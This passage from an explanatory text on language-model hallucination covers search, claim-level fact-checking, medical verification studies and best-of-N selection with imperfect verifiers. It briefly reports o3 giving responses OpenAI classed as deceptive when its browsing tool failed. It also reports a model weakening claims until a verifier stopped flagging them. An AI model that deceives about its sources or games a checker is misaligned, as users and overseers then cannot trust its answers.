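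A log of such a session can show each query and its results, which is more than Lewis and colleagues' system recorded. But the model receives all the results together in one input, so the log doesn't show which documents it used, and there is no equivalent of the 0.56 that came through the EarthSky article.

### Error rates with and without search

The best way to measure the effect of search is to give one model the same questions with search on and off. OpenAI did this for OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August of that year. The models wrote long answers to questions from three public sets. OpenAI's o3 model then listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them on the web. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and the companion chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* give the share of claims that were wrong:

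| Questions | gpt-5-thinking, search off | gpt-5-thinking, search on | o3, search off | o3, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad concepts (LongFact-Concepts) | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Specific people, places and things (LongFact-Objects) | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Biographies (FActScore) | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Search reduced errors in every row, by far the most for biographies, where it removed about three-quarters of them. This fits the earlier finding about birthdays and other rarely mentioned facts. The choice of model mattered more than search, since gpt-5-thinking without search made fewer errors than o3 with search on all three sets.

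A language model did the grading, so the exact percentages are uncertain. OpenAI had people check a similar grader, used on real ChatGPT conversations, and they agreed with it on 75% of claims. For those conversations, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* puts the share of wrong claims at 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking and 12.7% for o3. Both shares are much higher than those on the public sets, even though the models could search.

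Short-answer tests often measure only a model's memory. On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of the same questions, also excludes tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on it than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

FACTS covers both conditions. The figures for wrong answers below are what remains after subtracting the right answers and the questions a model declined:

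| Model | No search: right | No search: wrong | With search: right | With search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 22% | 84% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 31% | 78% | 13% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31% | 55% | 73% | 10% |

The difference between a model's scores with and without search doesn't measure the effect of search, because the two tests use different questions. Cheng and colleagues kept a question for the test without search only if five open-weight models had all failed it. For the test with search, they dropped any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory. The table is more useful for comparing models within one test. With search, Claude 4.5 Opus was right less often than Gemini 3 Pro but also wrong slightly less often, because it declined to answer 17% of the questions.

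In the one direct comparison Cheng and colleagues give, the Gemini models available when they built the test got 30% of two-step questions right without search and 38% with it. This small gain suggests that a search engine helps little if the model doesn't identify what to search for.

All of these models date from 2025, so the figures are better evidence about the effect of search than about the error rates of current systems.

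### How an answer goes wrong despite a search

A search may find nothing relevant, a bad source, or a good source that the model ignores or misreads.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) looked for such failures in three legal research tools whose makers had advertised retrieval as a remedy for hallucination. The researchers wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test so that they couldn't pick questions to suit the result. They graded every answer by hand, counting it as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

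| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without search. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was as low as Lexis+ AI's partly because it refused many questions or left out citations, and those responses counted as incomplete rather than as hallucinations. The questions were deliberately difficult, so lawyers may see fewer errors in everyday use. LexisNexis also released a new version soon after the test.

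The researchers found examples of all four failures. When they asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. It had in effect found nothing relevant and should have abstained. Other models have also failed to abstain when they lacked evidence. When OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors, it classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking. In a Columbia University study described by Fortune (2025), chatbots with search failed more than half the time when asked to identify news articles. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles and signaled doubt only 15 times.

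A bad source, such as a court decision that was later overruled, is harder to notice because the document may look right. Westlaw's tool stated an exception to a rule about which disputes certain courts may decide, in wording that matched a Missouri decision the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. The tool didn't cite the decision, which appeared only in the search results below the answer. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw was suppressing citations to overruled cases while still letting the model draw on them. If so, the claims most likely to be false had no citation for users to check.

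Ask Practical Law AI wrote that courts apply the "undue burden" standard to abortion laws, although the Supreme Court had abandoned that standard in 2022. The tool seems to have ignored good sources. All three articles it cited discuss the change, and one mentions the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title.

In a misreading, the answer does draw on the passage but gets it wrong. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

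Magesh and colleagues also estimated how often each kind of cause contributed to a hallucination. An answer could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that doesn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |

Better search would probably have helped Lexis+ AI most. Westlaw's tool often found useful documents but drew the wrong conclusion from them. The researchers could make these estimates because each tool listed the documents it had retrieved. None of the tools showed which parts of those documents reached the model, so in some cases the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had ignored the crucial sentence or never received it.

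### Did the model have enough to go on?

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to separate search failures from reading failures. A question has sufficient context if the retrieved text contains everything needed to give a plausible, definite answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

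The definition doesn't require the answer to be true. The EarthSky article is sufficient for the question about Saturn's moons, even though its count is out of date. A check for sufficiency therefore can't detect a bad source, but a system can run it without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments of sufficiency agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

Joren and colleagues then sorted the questions in three public test sets by whether the context was sufficient. In one set of multi-step questions, it was insufficient for 55.4% of them. Models did better with sufficient context but still gave some wrong answers, so better search alone would not have prevented every error. With insufficient context, the stronger models were right 35% to 62% of the time, partly from memory and partly by guessing. They also often gave a wrong answer when they should have declined.

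The models answered more questions when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of that drop is welcome because the documents often contain the answer. However, documents that are on topic but don't contain the answer can also make models decline less often, which is a risk.

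Models give some right answers even when the context is insufficient, and declining in every such case would discard them. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence. Like Watson, their system does this with logistic regression and answers only when the combined score is above a threshold. Compared with using the model's confidence alone, this raised accuracy on the answered questions by more than 5 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro on one test set, when it answered about 70% of the questions. It made no difference for Gemma, a smaller model, on the multi-step questions, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time to begin with.

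## Checking a finished draft claim by claim

Even with good documents in its input, a model can misread them or add something from memory. A system can look for these errors once the draft is finished. A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so most systems check the statements one at a time:

1. Split the draft into atomic claims.
2. Restore any context that a claim lost when it was cut out.
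3. Search for evidence on each claim.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it.
5. Keep, delete, rewrite or flag the claim.

Usually a language model does everything except the search, with a different instruction for each step.

### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose a model writes: "In October 2019, newly found moons brought Saturn's total to 82. It now has 285, more than any other planet. The largest is wider than Mercury. The total will pass 300 by 2028." The system might then produce this table:

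| Claim as first cut | With context restored | Evidence | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn's total is 82 | Saturn had 82 known moons in October 2019 | Science News article | Supported | Keep |
| It now has 285 | Saturn has 285 confirmed moons today | June 2026 list, which gives 293 | Contradicted | Change to 293 |
| It has more than any other planet | Saturn has more confirmed moons than any other planet | List of moons by planet | Supported | Keep |
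| The largest is wider than Mercury | Saturn's largest moon, Titan, is wider than Mercury | Table of diameters | Supported | Keep |
| The total will pass 300 by 2028 | Saturn will have more than 300 confirmed moons by 2028 | None found | Not enough evidence | Flag or delete |

The claim "Saturn's total is 82" is false today, although the sentence it came from, which was about 2019, is true. A system that skipped the second step would compare 82 with the current list, reject it and perhaps rewrite the sentence to say, wrongly, that Saturn had 293 moons in 2019. The claim "The largest is wider than Mercury" is ambiguous because it doesn't say which group of moons it means. A search might return Jupiter's moon Ganymede, the largest in the solar system. Ganymede is also wider than Mercury, so the system would reach the right verdict by checking the wrong moon.

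Models don't reliably restore the context that claims lose when they are extracted from a text. Scirè, Bejgu and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Mirage*, told GPT-4 to extract self-contained claims without pronouns as subjects, but in their example from a passage on the Amazon rainforest, one of the five claims begins with "It" and another with "The region". Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, added names, dates and places by hand to claims from 92 machine-written news stories.

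### Turning claims into a score

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used claim checking to measure how accurate a model's long answers are. The score of one answer is

f(y) = (claims in y that the source supports) / (all claims in y)

and a model's FActScore is the average over the questions it doesn't decline. Min and colleagues asked models for biographies and checked them against Wikipedia. The ChatGPT of early 2023 scored 58%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 72%. Scoring whole sentences would have been too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

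Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version, which came within 2% of the human result for a model's total score. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out in that total, so the 2% figure doesn't show how reliable any single verdict is.

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia roughly meet these conditions. But web search results on Saturn's moons contradict each other, and in a medical answer a wrong dose matters more than a wrong date.

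Weighting claims equally also makes the score depend on how the draft is split. A draft with one true and one false statement scores 50%, but if the splitter words the true one in three ways, the draft scores 75%. *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (2025) reports that CHECK, a medical fact-checking system, switched to GPT-4 for splitting because Llama 3.3 70B produced wordier and duplicate claims.

Min and colleagues warn that a model can raise its FActScore by writing less, since the score measures precision and ignores what the answer leaves out. Wei and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. As *HalluLens* (2025) explains, SAFE checks claims with GPT-3.5 and Google Search, and its developers combine precision with a measure of length. If S is the number of supported claims and K the number that readers would like to have, then

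recall = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With K = 64, an answer with 10 claims, all correct, has 100% precision but an F1@64 of 27%. An answer with 60 correct claims and 10 wrong ones scores 90%. The choice of measure also changed the ranking of real models. On LongFact, the question set OpenAI later used for GPT-5, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 92.8%, but its F1@64 was 73.5%, below GPT-4 Turbo's 95.0%.

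### Repairing the draft

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) had already built *RARR* ("Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision"), a system that edits the draft instead of scoring it. It writes questions about the draft, searches Google for each and keeps the most relevant snippets. A language model then checks whether the draft and each snippet give the same answer to the question. If they disagree, the model edits the draft, changing as little as possible. RARR returns the revised text with up to five snippets as an attribution report.

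One of the examples that Gao and colleagues put in RARR's instructions concerns the nasal cycle, in which airflow alternates between the nostrils. The draft puts the switch at about every 45 minutes during sleep. The snippet used to correct it gives an average of about two hours but doesn't mention sleep. The corrected text has the nostrils switching every two hours during sleep, so even this example of a good edit applies a general figure to a narrower claim.

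Gao and colleagues measured attribution, the share of sentences that the evidence fully supports, but they saw that an editor could get 100% by replacing the draft with any retrieved document. They therefore measured preservation as well:

preservation = intent × max(1 − edits/length, 0)

Here "intent" is 1 if human raters find that the revision fully keeps the draft's purpose and 0 otherwise, "edits" is the number of single-character changes, and "length" is the number of characters in the draft.

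Kang, Ni and Yao (2023), in *EVER*, argue against waiting for a complete draft before checking it, because one false sentence can lead the model to write more false ones. EVER checks each sentence before the model writes the next. It labels each fact true, false or "not enough information", rewrites the sentence if necessary and marks it "not sure" if evidence is still missing. On biographies by GPT-3.5 Turbo, Kang and colleagues report a FActScore of 71.8% without checking, 74.3% with RARR and 94.5% with EVER. This metric favors EVER because it gives RARR no credit for preserving the draft. Developers can also use claim verdicts to train the generator, as Kang and colleagues did and as *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes for medical answers.

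### Checking without looking at the draft

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for having a model check its own draft without search. The model writes a draft, plans questions to test its facts, answers them and revises the draft. In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but when asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago.

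A model that can see its draft while answering questions about it may repeat the draft's errors. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this on biographies by Llama 65B, an open-weight model from early 2023. In the "joint" version, the model wrote its questions and answers in one go, with the draft in its input. In the "factored" version, it answered each question separately, without seeing the draft. In a further version, the model also explicitly compared each answer with the draft. The last column below is the score multiplied by the number of claims, so it is approximate.

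| Method | FActScore | Claims per biography | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 |
| Answers written in sight of the draft | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 |
| Answers written separately | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Separate answers, then an explicit comparison | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 |

Hiding the draft raised the score by 2.9 percentage points, and the explicit comparison added another 7.7. The comparison also preserved more supported claims. The full version removed nearly four unsupported claims per biography and lost about half a supported one, while both simpler versions lost more than one supported claim.

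The loss was larger when the model had to list people of a given profession born in a given city. The best version, which also hid the draft, cut the average number of wrong names by about three-quarters, from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of right names by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. That trade may suit someone compiling a list for publication but not someone looking for leads to follow up.

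Open questions such as "Where was she born?" also worked better than yes/no questions, because the model tended to answer yes whatever claim the question contained.

Chain-of-Verification can catch an error only if the model answers correctly when asked differently. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data the method may confirm wrong answers, especially in specialized fields.

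### Verifiers from 2025 and 2026

Huang, Yang and Arase (2026), in *DiVA*, separated the search for evidence from the final judgment. One model searches until it has enough evidence and condenses what it found. A second component, trained for the purpose, reads the condensed notes and outputs a score. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same question, one more factual than the other, and the training minimizes

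L = max(0, m − (score of better answer − score of worse answer))

The loss is zero once the better answer scores at least the margin m higher than the other. The developers therefore only have to decide which of two answers is better, not how many points each deserves.

DiVA was tested on 1,679 questions, each with a correct, an intermediate and an incorrect answer. The figures show how often each verifier ranked the correct answer first. Random guessing would do so a third of the time. The last three rows use the same small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B.

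| Verifier | General questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's method with GPT-4 | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| Prompted model, no search | 71.0% | 56.4% |
| Prompted model with search | 80.0% | 65.7% |
| DiVA | 88.4% | 79.9% |

Without the condensing step, DiVA's accuracy on multi-step questions fell to 67.8%, so most of its lead over the prompted model with search depended on removing irrelevant material. DiVA's training questions came from two of the six question sets in the test, and FActScore's method was meant for long texts. On PopQA, which DiVA hadn't trained on, it still beat the prompted model with search by 9 points. DiVA gives each short answer a single score, so it can't show which part of a paragraph is wrong.

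*Generate but Verify* (Filice, Haramaty and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a retrieval system return each answer with a prediction of whether the retrieved passages support it. The paper calls this support "faithfulness". When the prediction is negative, other software can use a fallback, such as declining to answer. The paper adapts precision and recall to judge the answer and the prediction together, and shows that improving these measures also improves the larger systems that rely on the answers and predictions.

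Scirè and colleagues tested whether models can find a single error in a fluent passage. To build their dataset, LLM-Oasis, they had GPT-4 extract the claims from each Wikipedia passage, falsify one, and write two new versions, one true and one containing the false claim. One false version, for example, places most of the Amazon forest in Peru instead of Brazil. The dataset covers about 81,000 Wikipedia pages, and people checked roughly 2,000 passages for use as a test. GPT-4o classified 60% of passages correctly without search and 68% with retrieved documents, compared with about 50% for guessing. Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, may well do better.

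### Medical answers checked against guidelines

In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) ran the full procedure with GPT-4o. The model was given passages from medical guidelines and wrote an answer. The system then split the answer into claims, retrieved new passages for each one, rewrote the claims it judged false and checked them again, up to three times. The patient's details in the question also counted as evidence, because guidelines don't contain facts such as a particular patient's age.

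Human raters compared the answers before and after checking. Tumor boards are meetings at which specialists plan a cancer patient's treatment.

| Questions | Wrong claims caught | Flags that were correct | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to tune the system (50) | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer (60) | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
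| Real tumor board cases (40) | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology (65) | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

Checking helped more answers than it harmed in every set, and it helped most with the tumor board cases, which had no ready answer in a guideline. The "80% hallucination detection rate" in the study's abstract is for a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the questions used for tuning. GPT-4o's rates on the three cancer sets were 50%, 38% and 25%. These rates are uncertain because only 1% to 2% of GPT-4o's claims were hallucinations. With 428 claims in the tuning set, a 50% rate means catching about two hallucinations out of four.

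Vladika and colleagues also compared claim checking with self-refine, in which a model criticizes its whole answer and rewrites it. On AMEGA, an automatically graded test of adherence to medical guidelines, GPT-4o improved from 25.4 to 26.5 points with claim checking and to 28.3 with self-refine. The two methods did about equally well for recent Gemini models, while claim checking was clearly better for the small Llama 3.2 3B. For strong models, the record that claim checking leaves is therefore a better reason to use it than any improvement in the answers.

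### When the check is wrong

Every step can introduce errors. The splitter may omit a claim or drop a condition, the search may return the wrong document, and the judge may misinterpret a relevant document. Even if every claim passes, the paragraph's conclusion may be stronger than the claims together justify.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) measured how often the verifier was wrong. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory, and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against European guidelines. The researchers ran the system three times with each of four search setups. They then reviewed all 606 claims the verifier had marked as contradicted in its first pass, and a physician confirmed the ones the researchers judged to be real hallucinations.

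Only 284 of the 606 claims, or 47%, were real hallucinations. In 235 cases the claim agreed with the guideline and the verifier was wrong. The other 87 claims were correct according to another source or followed a different version of the guideline.

A verifier can accept nearly every true claim and still raise almost as many false alarms as correct flags. Suppose 40 of a draft's 1,000 claims are false. If the verifier catches half of them and wrongly rejects 2% of the 960 true ones, it produces 20 correct flags and about 19 false alarms. For the same verifier, the share of flags that are false alarms rises as drafts become more accurate.

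False alarms do the most harm when the system acts on them. Of 75 distinct claims that the verifier wrongly rejected, rewriting made 15 wrong and weakened 17. Masimov and colleagues observed that the model sometimes kept weakening a claim until the verifier stopped flagging it. The final answers still contained 49 flagged claims that were wrong, including 17 that corrections had introduced.

According to the abstract, the pipeline cut genuine errors in final answers to 1.7%, but this figure counts only answers with a wrong claim that the verifier still flagged. The physician also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. From this sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 of 14,274. The estimate is uncertain (95 to 963), but even the low end exceeds the 49 flagged errors.

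### More evidence, more verdicts

Adding search doesn't always help. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 judge claims from news stories that GPT-4o had made up or altered, such as a report of a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. Without search, GPT-4 often couldn't decide. With Google results in its input, it was undecided far less often, but it made more wrong judgments as well as more right ones. Some results were irrelevant or poor. Even when the search found nothing, GPT-4 tended to guess instead of abstaining.

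More retrieval did help in *VeriFact* (2025), which checks clinical text against a patient's own health record. Accuracy was still rising at 50 retrieved facts, the most the researchers' hardware could handle. The two results are compatible because everything in a patient's record concerns that patient, whereas the web contains many pages that resemble a claim but have no bearing on it. Masimov and colleagues got their best results by restricting the search to the relevant guideline and section, which raised the share of correct flags from 47% to 51%.

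A verdict of "not enough evidence" lets the verifier avoid guessing, but it helps only if the system acts on it. EVER warns the reader about such claims. Masimov and colleagues' verifier could mark a claim "unverifiable", but their pipeline kept these claims in the answer, just as it kept confirmed ones. Deleting them all would reduce the risk of leaving in false claims, but would also remove true ones for which the search missed the evidence.

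Repeating the check also helps. One run of Masimov and colleagues' system caught 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct hallucinations they had confirmed, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. A second verifier can help people choose which claims to review. When GPT-5.4 reviewed a sample of accepted claims, the physician found errors in 27% of those it disputed and 2% of the others. It disputed only 11 claims, so the 27% figure is uncertain. GPT-5.4 did not reliably filter out false alarms. It agreed with 113 of the 235 flags that people had judged mistaken.

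### What the table of claims adds

If the system returns only the revised paragraph about Saturn, the reader sees that the planet has 293 moons, but not that the draft gave 285 or which list supplied the correction. If the system deleted the prediction about 2028, the reader can't tell that it was ever there. The table of claims shows all of this, and a reader can check the change by opening one document.

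The table is even more useful when the verifier is wrong. Suppose the system has changed the 2019 total from 82 to 293. That sentence would sound as certain as the rest of the revised paragraph, but the table would show an overseer the claim "Saturn's total is 82" next to a list from 2026, and they could quickly see that the claim had lost its date. Masimov and colleagues could do their audit because the system stored a verdict, a passage and a one-sentence reason for each claim. VeriFact gives clinicians a similar score sheet.

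People still have to check the table's links. When Vladika and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the guideline passage that best matched each claim, its first choice was correct 75% of the time, and the correct passage was among its top three 92% of the time. They also cite a randomized trial in which doctors trusted AI recommendations more when they came as separate claims linked to guidelines. Greater trust helps only to the extent that the verdicts and links are right. A claim that the splitter missed has no row in the table, so an overseer also needs the original draft to find claims the system never checked.

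## Choosing among several candidates with a fallible verifier

Claim checking repairs a single draft, but a system can also write many complete answers and return the one its verifier scores highest. Watson did this with hand-built scorers. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) did it with large language models, and researchers still use its design.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems. One problem asks how much dog food a kennel needs for a week if it has three German shepherds that each eat 5 kilograms a day and two bulldogs that each eat 3 kilograms a day. The correct answer is 147 kilograms, but a model with 6 billion parameters, answering once, gave 49 because it left out the number of shepherds and the amount each bulldog eats. A model that writes its solution token by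 token has no built-in way to go back and fix such a mistake.

Cobbe and colleagues therefore trained a second model to judge the solutions:

1. Train the generator briefly on worked solutions.
2. Have it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. Train the verifier to predict these labels from the problem and the solution.

For a new problem, the generator writes 100 solutions and the system returns the one with the highest score. With this method, the 6-billion-parameter model solved the kennel problem and slightly outperformed, over the whole test, a 175-billion-parameter model that answered each problem once. Judging by parameter counts, though, generating and scoring 100 solutions takes about seven times as much computing as generating one with the larger model.

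The verifier outputs a score after every token, so a person can see where the score fell. In one hand-picked example, it dropped after the solution put someone's spending at $64 instead of $88, which locates the error but doesn't explain it. The labels also limit how reliable the scores can be, because they counted a solution as right even if it reached the right number through faulty reasoning.

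Accuracy rose with the number of candidate solutions up to about 400, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that a longer search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores very highly.

### Coverage is not accuracy

If each candidate is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the coverage of N candidates (the chance that at least one is correct) is

C = 1 − (1 − p)^N

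Someone who guesses at random on a four-option question is right 25% of the time. Ten such guesses include the right option 94% of the time, but the guesser still doesn't know which option is right.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured this gap on 128 problems from MATH, a harder set than GSM8K. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, write 10,000 solutions to each problem. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 solutions to 98.4% with 10,000. They then tried to select the right solution using majority voting, which returns the most common final answer, and trained scoring models. Over the same range, the largest improvement any of these methods achieved was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports about 43% for majority voting on the same data.

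The extra coverage comes from problems the model solves only a few times in thousands of attempts. A majority vote nearly always misses those solutions, because some wrong answer is more common.

Coverage can also be harder to raise than the average solve rate suggests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved MATH problems in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten attempts. Iyengar calculates that it solves 61% within ten attempts, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

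Coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, turns into accuracy when a program can check whether an answer is right. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, Brown and colleagues raised the share that one model fixed from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. But they used the same software tests to select the successful attempts and to score them. A programmer with a new bug usually has no such tests, so the 56% is better read as coverage than as accuracy.

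### The success formula

Iyengar derives a formula for how often a system with an imperfect verifier returns a right answer. The verifier accepts or rejects each candidate. The system returns one of the accepted candidates at random, or abstains if there are none. Three numbers describe the system:

- p, the solve rate, is the share of candidates that are correct.
- t, the true acceptance rate, is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts.
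- f, the false acceptance rate, is the share of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts.

A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = t × p. It is wrong and accepted with probability f × (1 − p). The verifier therefore accepts a candidate with probability

s = a + f × (1 − p)

Choosing at random among the accepted candidates gives the same odds as going through the candidates one by one and returning the first that the verifier accepts. The first candidate is correct and accepted with probability a. For the second to be the one returned, the verifier must have rejected the first, so the second contributes (1 − s) × a, the third (1 − s)² × a, and so on. The sum over N candidates is

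S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The expression in the second pair of brackets is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one candidate. It approaches 1 as N grows, so success approaches a/s, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. This share is the precision ceiling, and generating more candidates cannot raise accuracy above it.

Suppose the generator solves a problem 30% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. Then the probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted is a = 0.27, the probability that it is accepted at all is s = 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41, and the ceiling on accuracy is a/s ≈ 66%.

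| Candidates | At least one is correct | System returns a right answer | System returns a wrong answer | System abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 14% | 59% |
| 4 | 76% | 58% | 30% | 12% |
| 10 | 97% | 66% | 34% | 0.5% |

With a single candidate, the verifier lowers the share of right answers by 3 percentage points but cuts wrong answers from 70% to 14%. With ten candidates, the system almost never abstains, so it returns more right answers but also more than twice as many wrong ones. Further candidates would raise the share of right answers by less than half a percentage point.

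The ceiling is much lower for harder problems. If the generator solves a problem only 5% of the time, there are 19 wrong candidates for every right one. The same verifier then accepts about four wrong candidates for each right one, and the ceiling falls to 19%. The cardiology verifier raised so many false alarms for the same reason.

For the hard problem, cutting the false acceptance rate from 20% to 2% raises the ceiling from 19% to 70%, although the system then needs about 40 candidates to reach 65%. Raising the true acceptance rate from 90% to 100% would lift the ceiling only to 21%. Generating more candidates can make up for wrongly rejected ones, but not for wrongly accepted ones.

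The formula assumes that candidates for the same problem are independent. Iyengar acknowledges that near-duplicate answers break this assumption, especially when there are many candidates. Systems that return the highest-scoring candidate, such as Cobbe and colleagues', also depart from the formula. As they sample more candidates, their accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among candidates scored at the top of the verifier's scale. If those candidates are correct less often than ones scored slightly lower, accuracy falls as the search gets longer, which would explain the decline after 400 solutions.

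### When a wrong answer is costly

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already argued that false acceptances limit what repeated attempts can achieve. They used the standard tests from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, as the verifier, and a longer set of tests, HumanEval+, to check whether accepted programs were correct. One task was to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. One model's program converted decimals to whole numbers but passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

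A larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs were wrong. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that a weak model often can't match a strong one, however many attempts it gets. For example, if 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, more attempts won't make it as accurate as a strong model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt.

They then gave each right program a reward of 1 and each wrong one a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if attempts cost nothing, and with a large enough penalty it was zero.

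The success formula helps explain this. For a single problem, returning accepted answers is worthwhile only if the precision ceiling is above k/(1 + k), where k is the penalty. The same threshold applied to Watson's confidence, and for k = 4 it is 80%. The problem with a ceiling of 66% therefore isn't worth attempting, while every extra attempt helps on one with a ceiling of 90%. A real set of tasks contains both kinds. The system solves most of the easy ones within a few attempts, so later attempts go mainly to hard problems, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. For some models, including the Code Llama family, errors grew more slowly and the best number of attempts was much higher at low penalties. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

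Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics in *Mining or Synthesis?*, a study of how to choose training examples. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before the verifier accepted a solution, and had people check a sample of the accepted solutions. People judged 28% of them wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. When a language model did the checking instead, the last figure was only 24%.

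The number of rejected attempts is therefore useful evidence about an accepted answer. Two answers with the same verdict may deserve different levels of trust if one was the first candidate and the other the eighth. An overseer can use this evidence only if the system keeps, or at least counts, the rejected candidates.

### Changing the generator changes the verifier's error rate

Iyengar measured the false acceptance rate of HumanEval's standard tests, meaning the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, for 17 models. It ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small older model, to 31% for the stronger GPT-4o. This finding is compatible with that of Stroebl and colleagues because they measured a different rate, the share of accepted programs that are wrong.

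Tests can miss a larger share of a strong model's errors than a weak model's, even when a smaller share of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong. Suppose a weak model solves 10% of tasks, a strong one solves 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. If the tests also accept 1.5% of the weak model's wrong programs, 100 attempts yield 10 correct programs and an average of 1.35 wrong ones that pass, so about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If the tests accept 31% of the strong model's wrong programs, 100 attempts yield 90 correct programs and an average of 3.1 wrong ones that pass, so about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong.

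A developer can partly correct for this when the verifier outputs a score. Iyengar compared two Llama models of different sizes using 19 scoring models with fixed thresholds. With 16 of them, the larger Llama model's wrong answers passed more often. The difference disappeared after Iyengar adjusted each threshold so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed. A test suite that only passes or fails a program has no threshold to adjust. With either kind of verifier, a developer who replaces the generator should measure the error rates again, much as IBM had to retrain Watson's ranking weights after changing a component.

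### When more judges don't help

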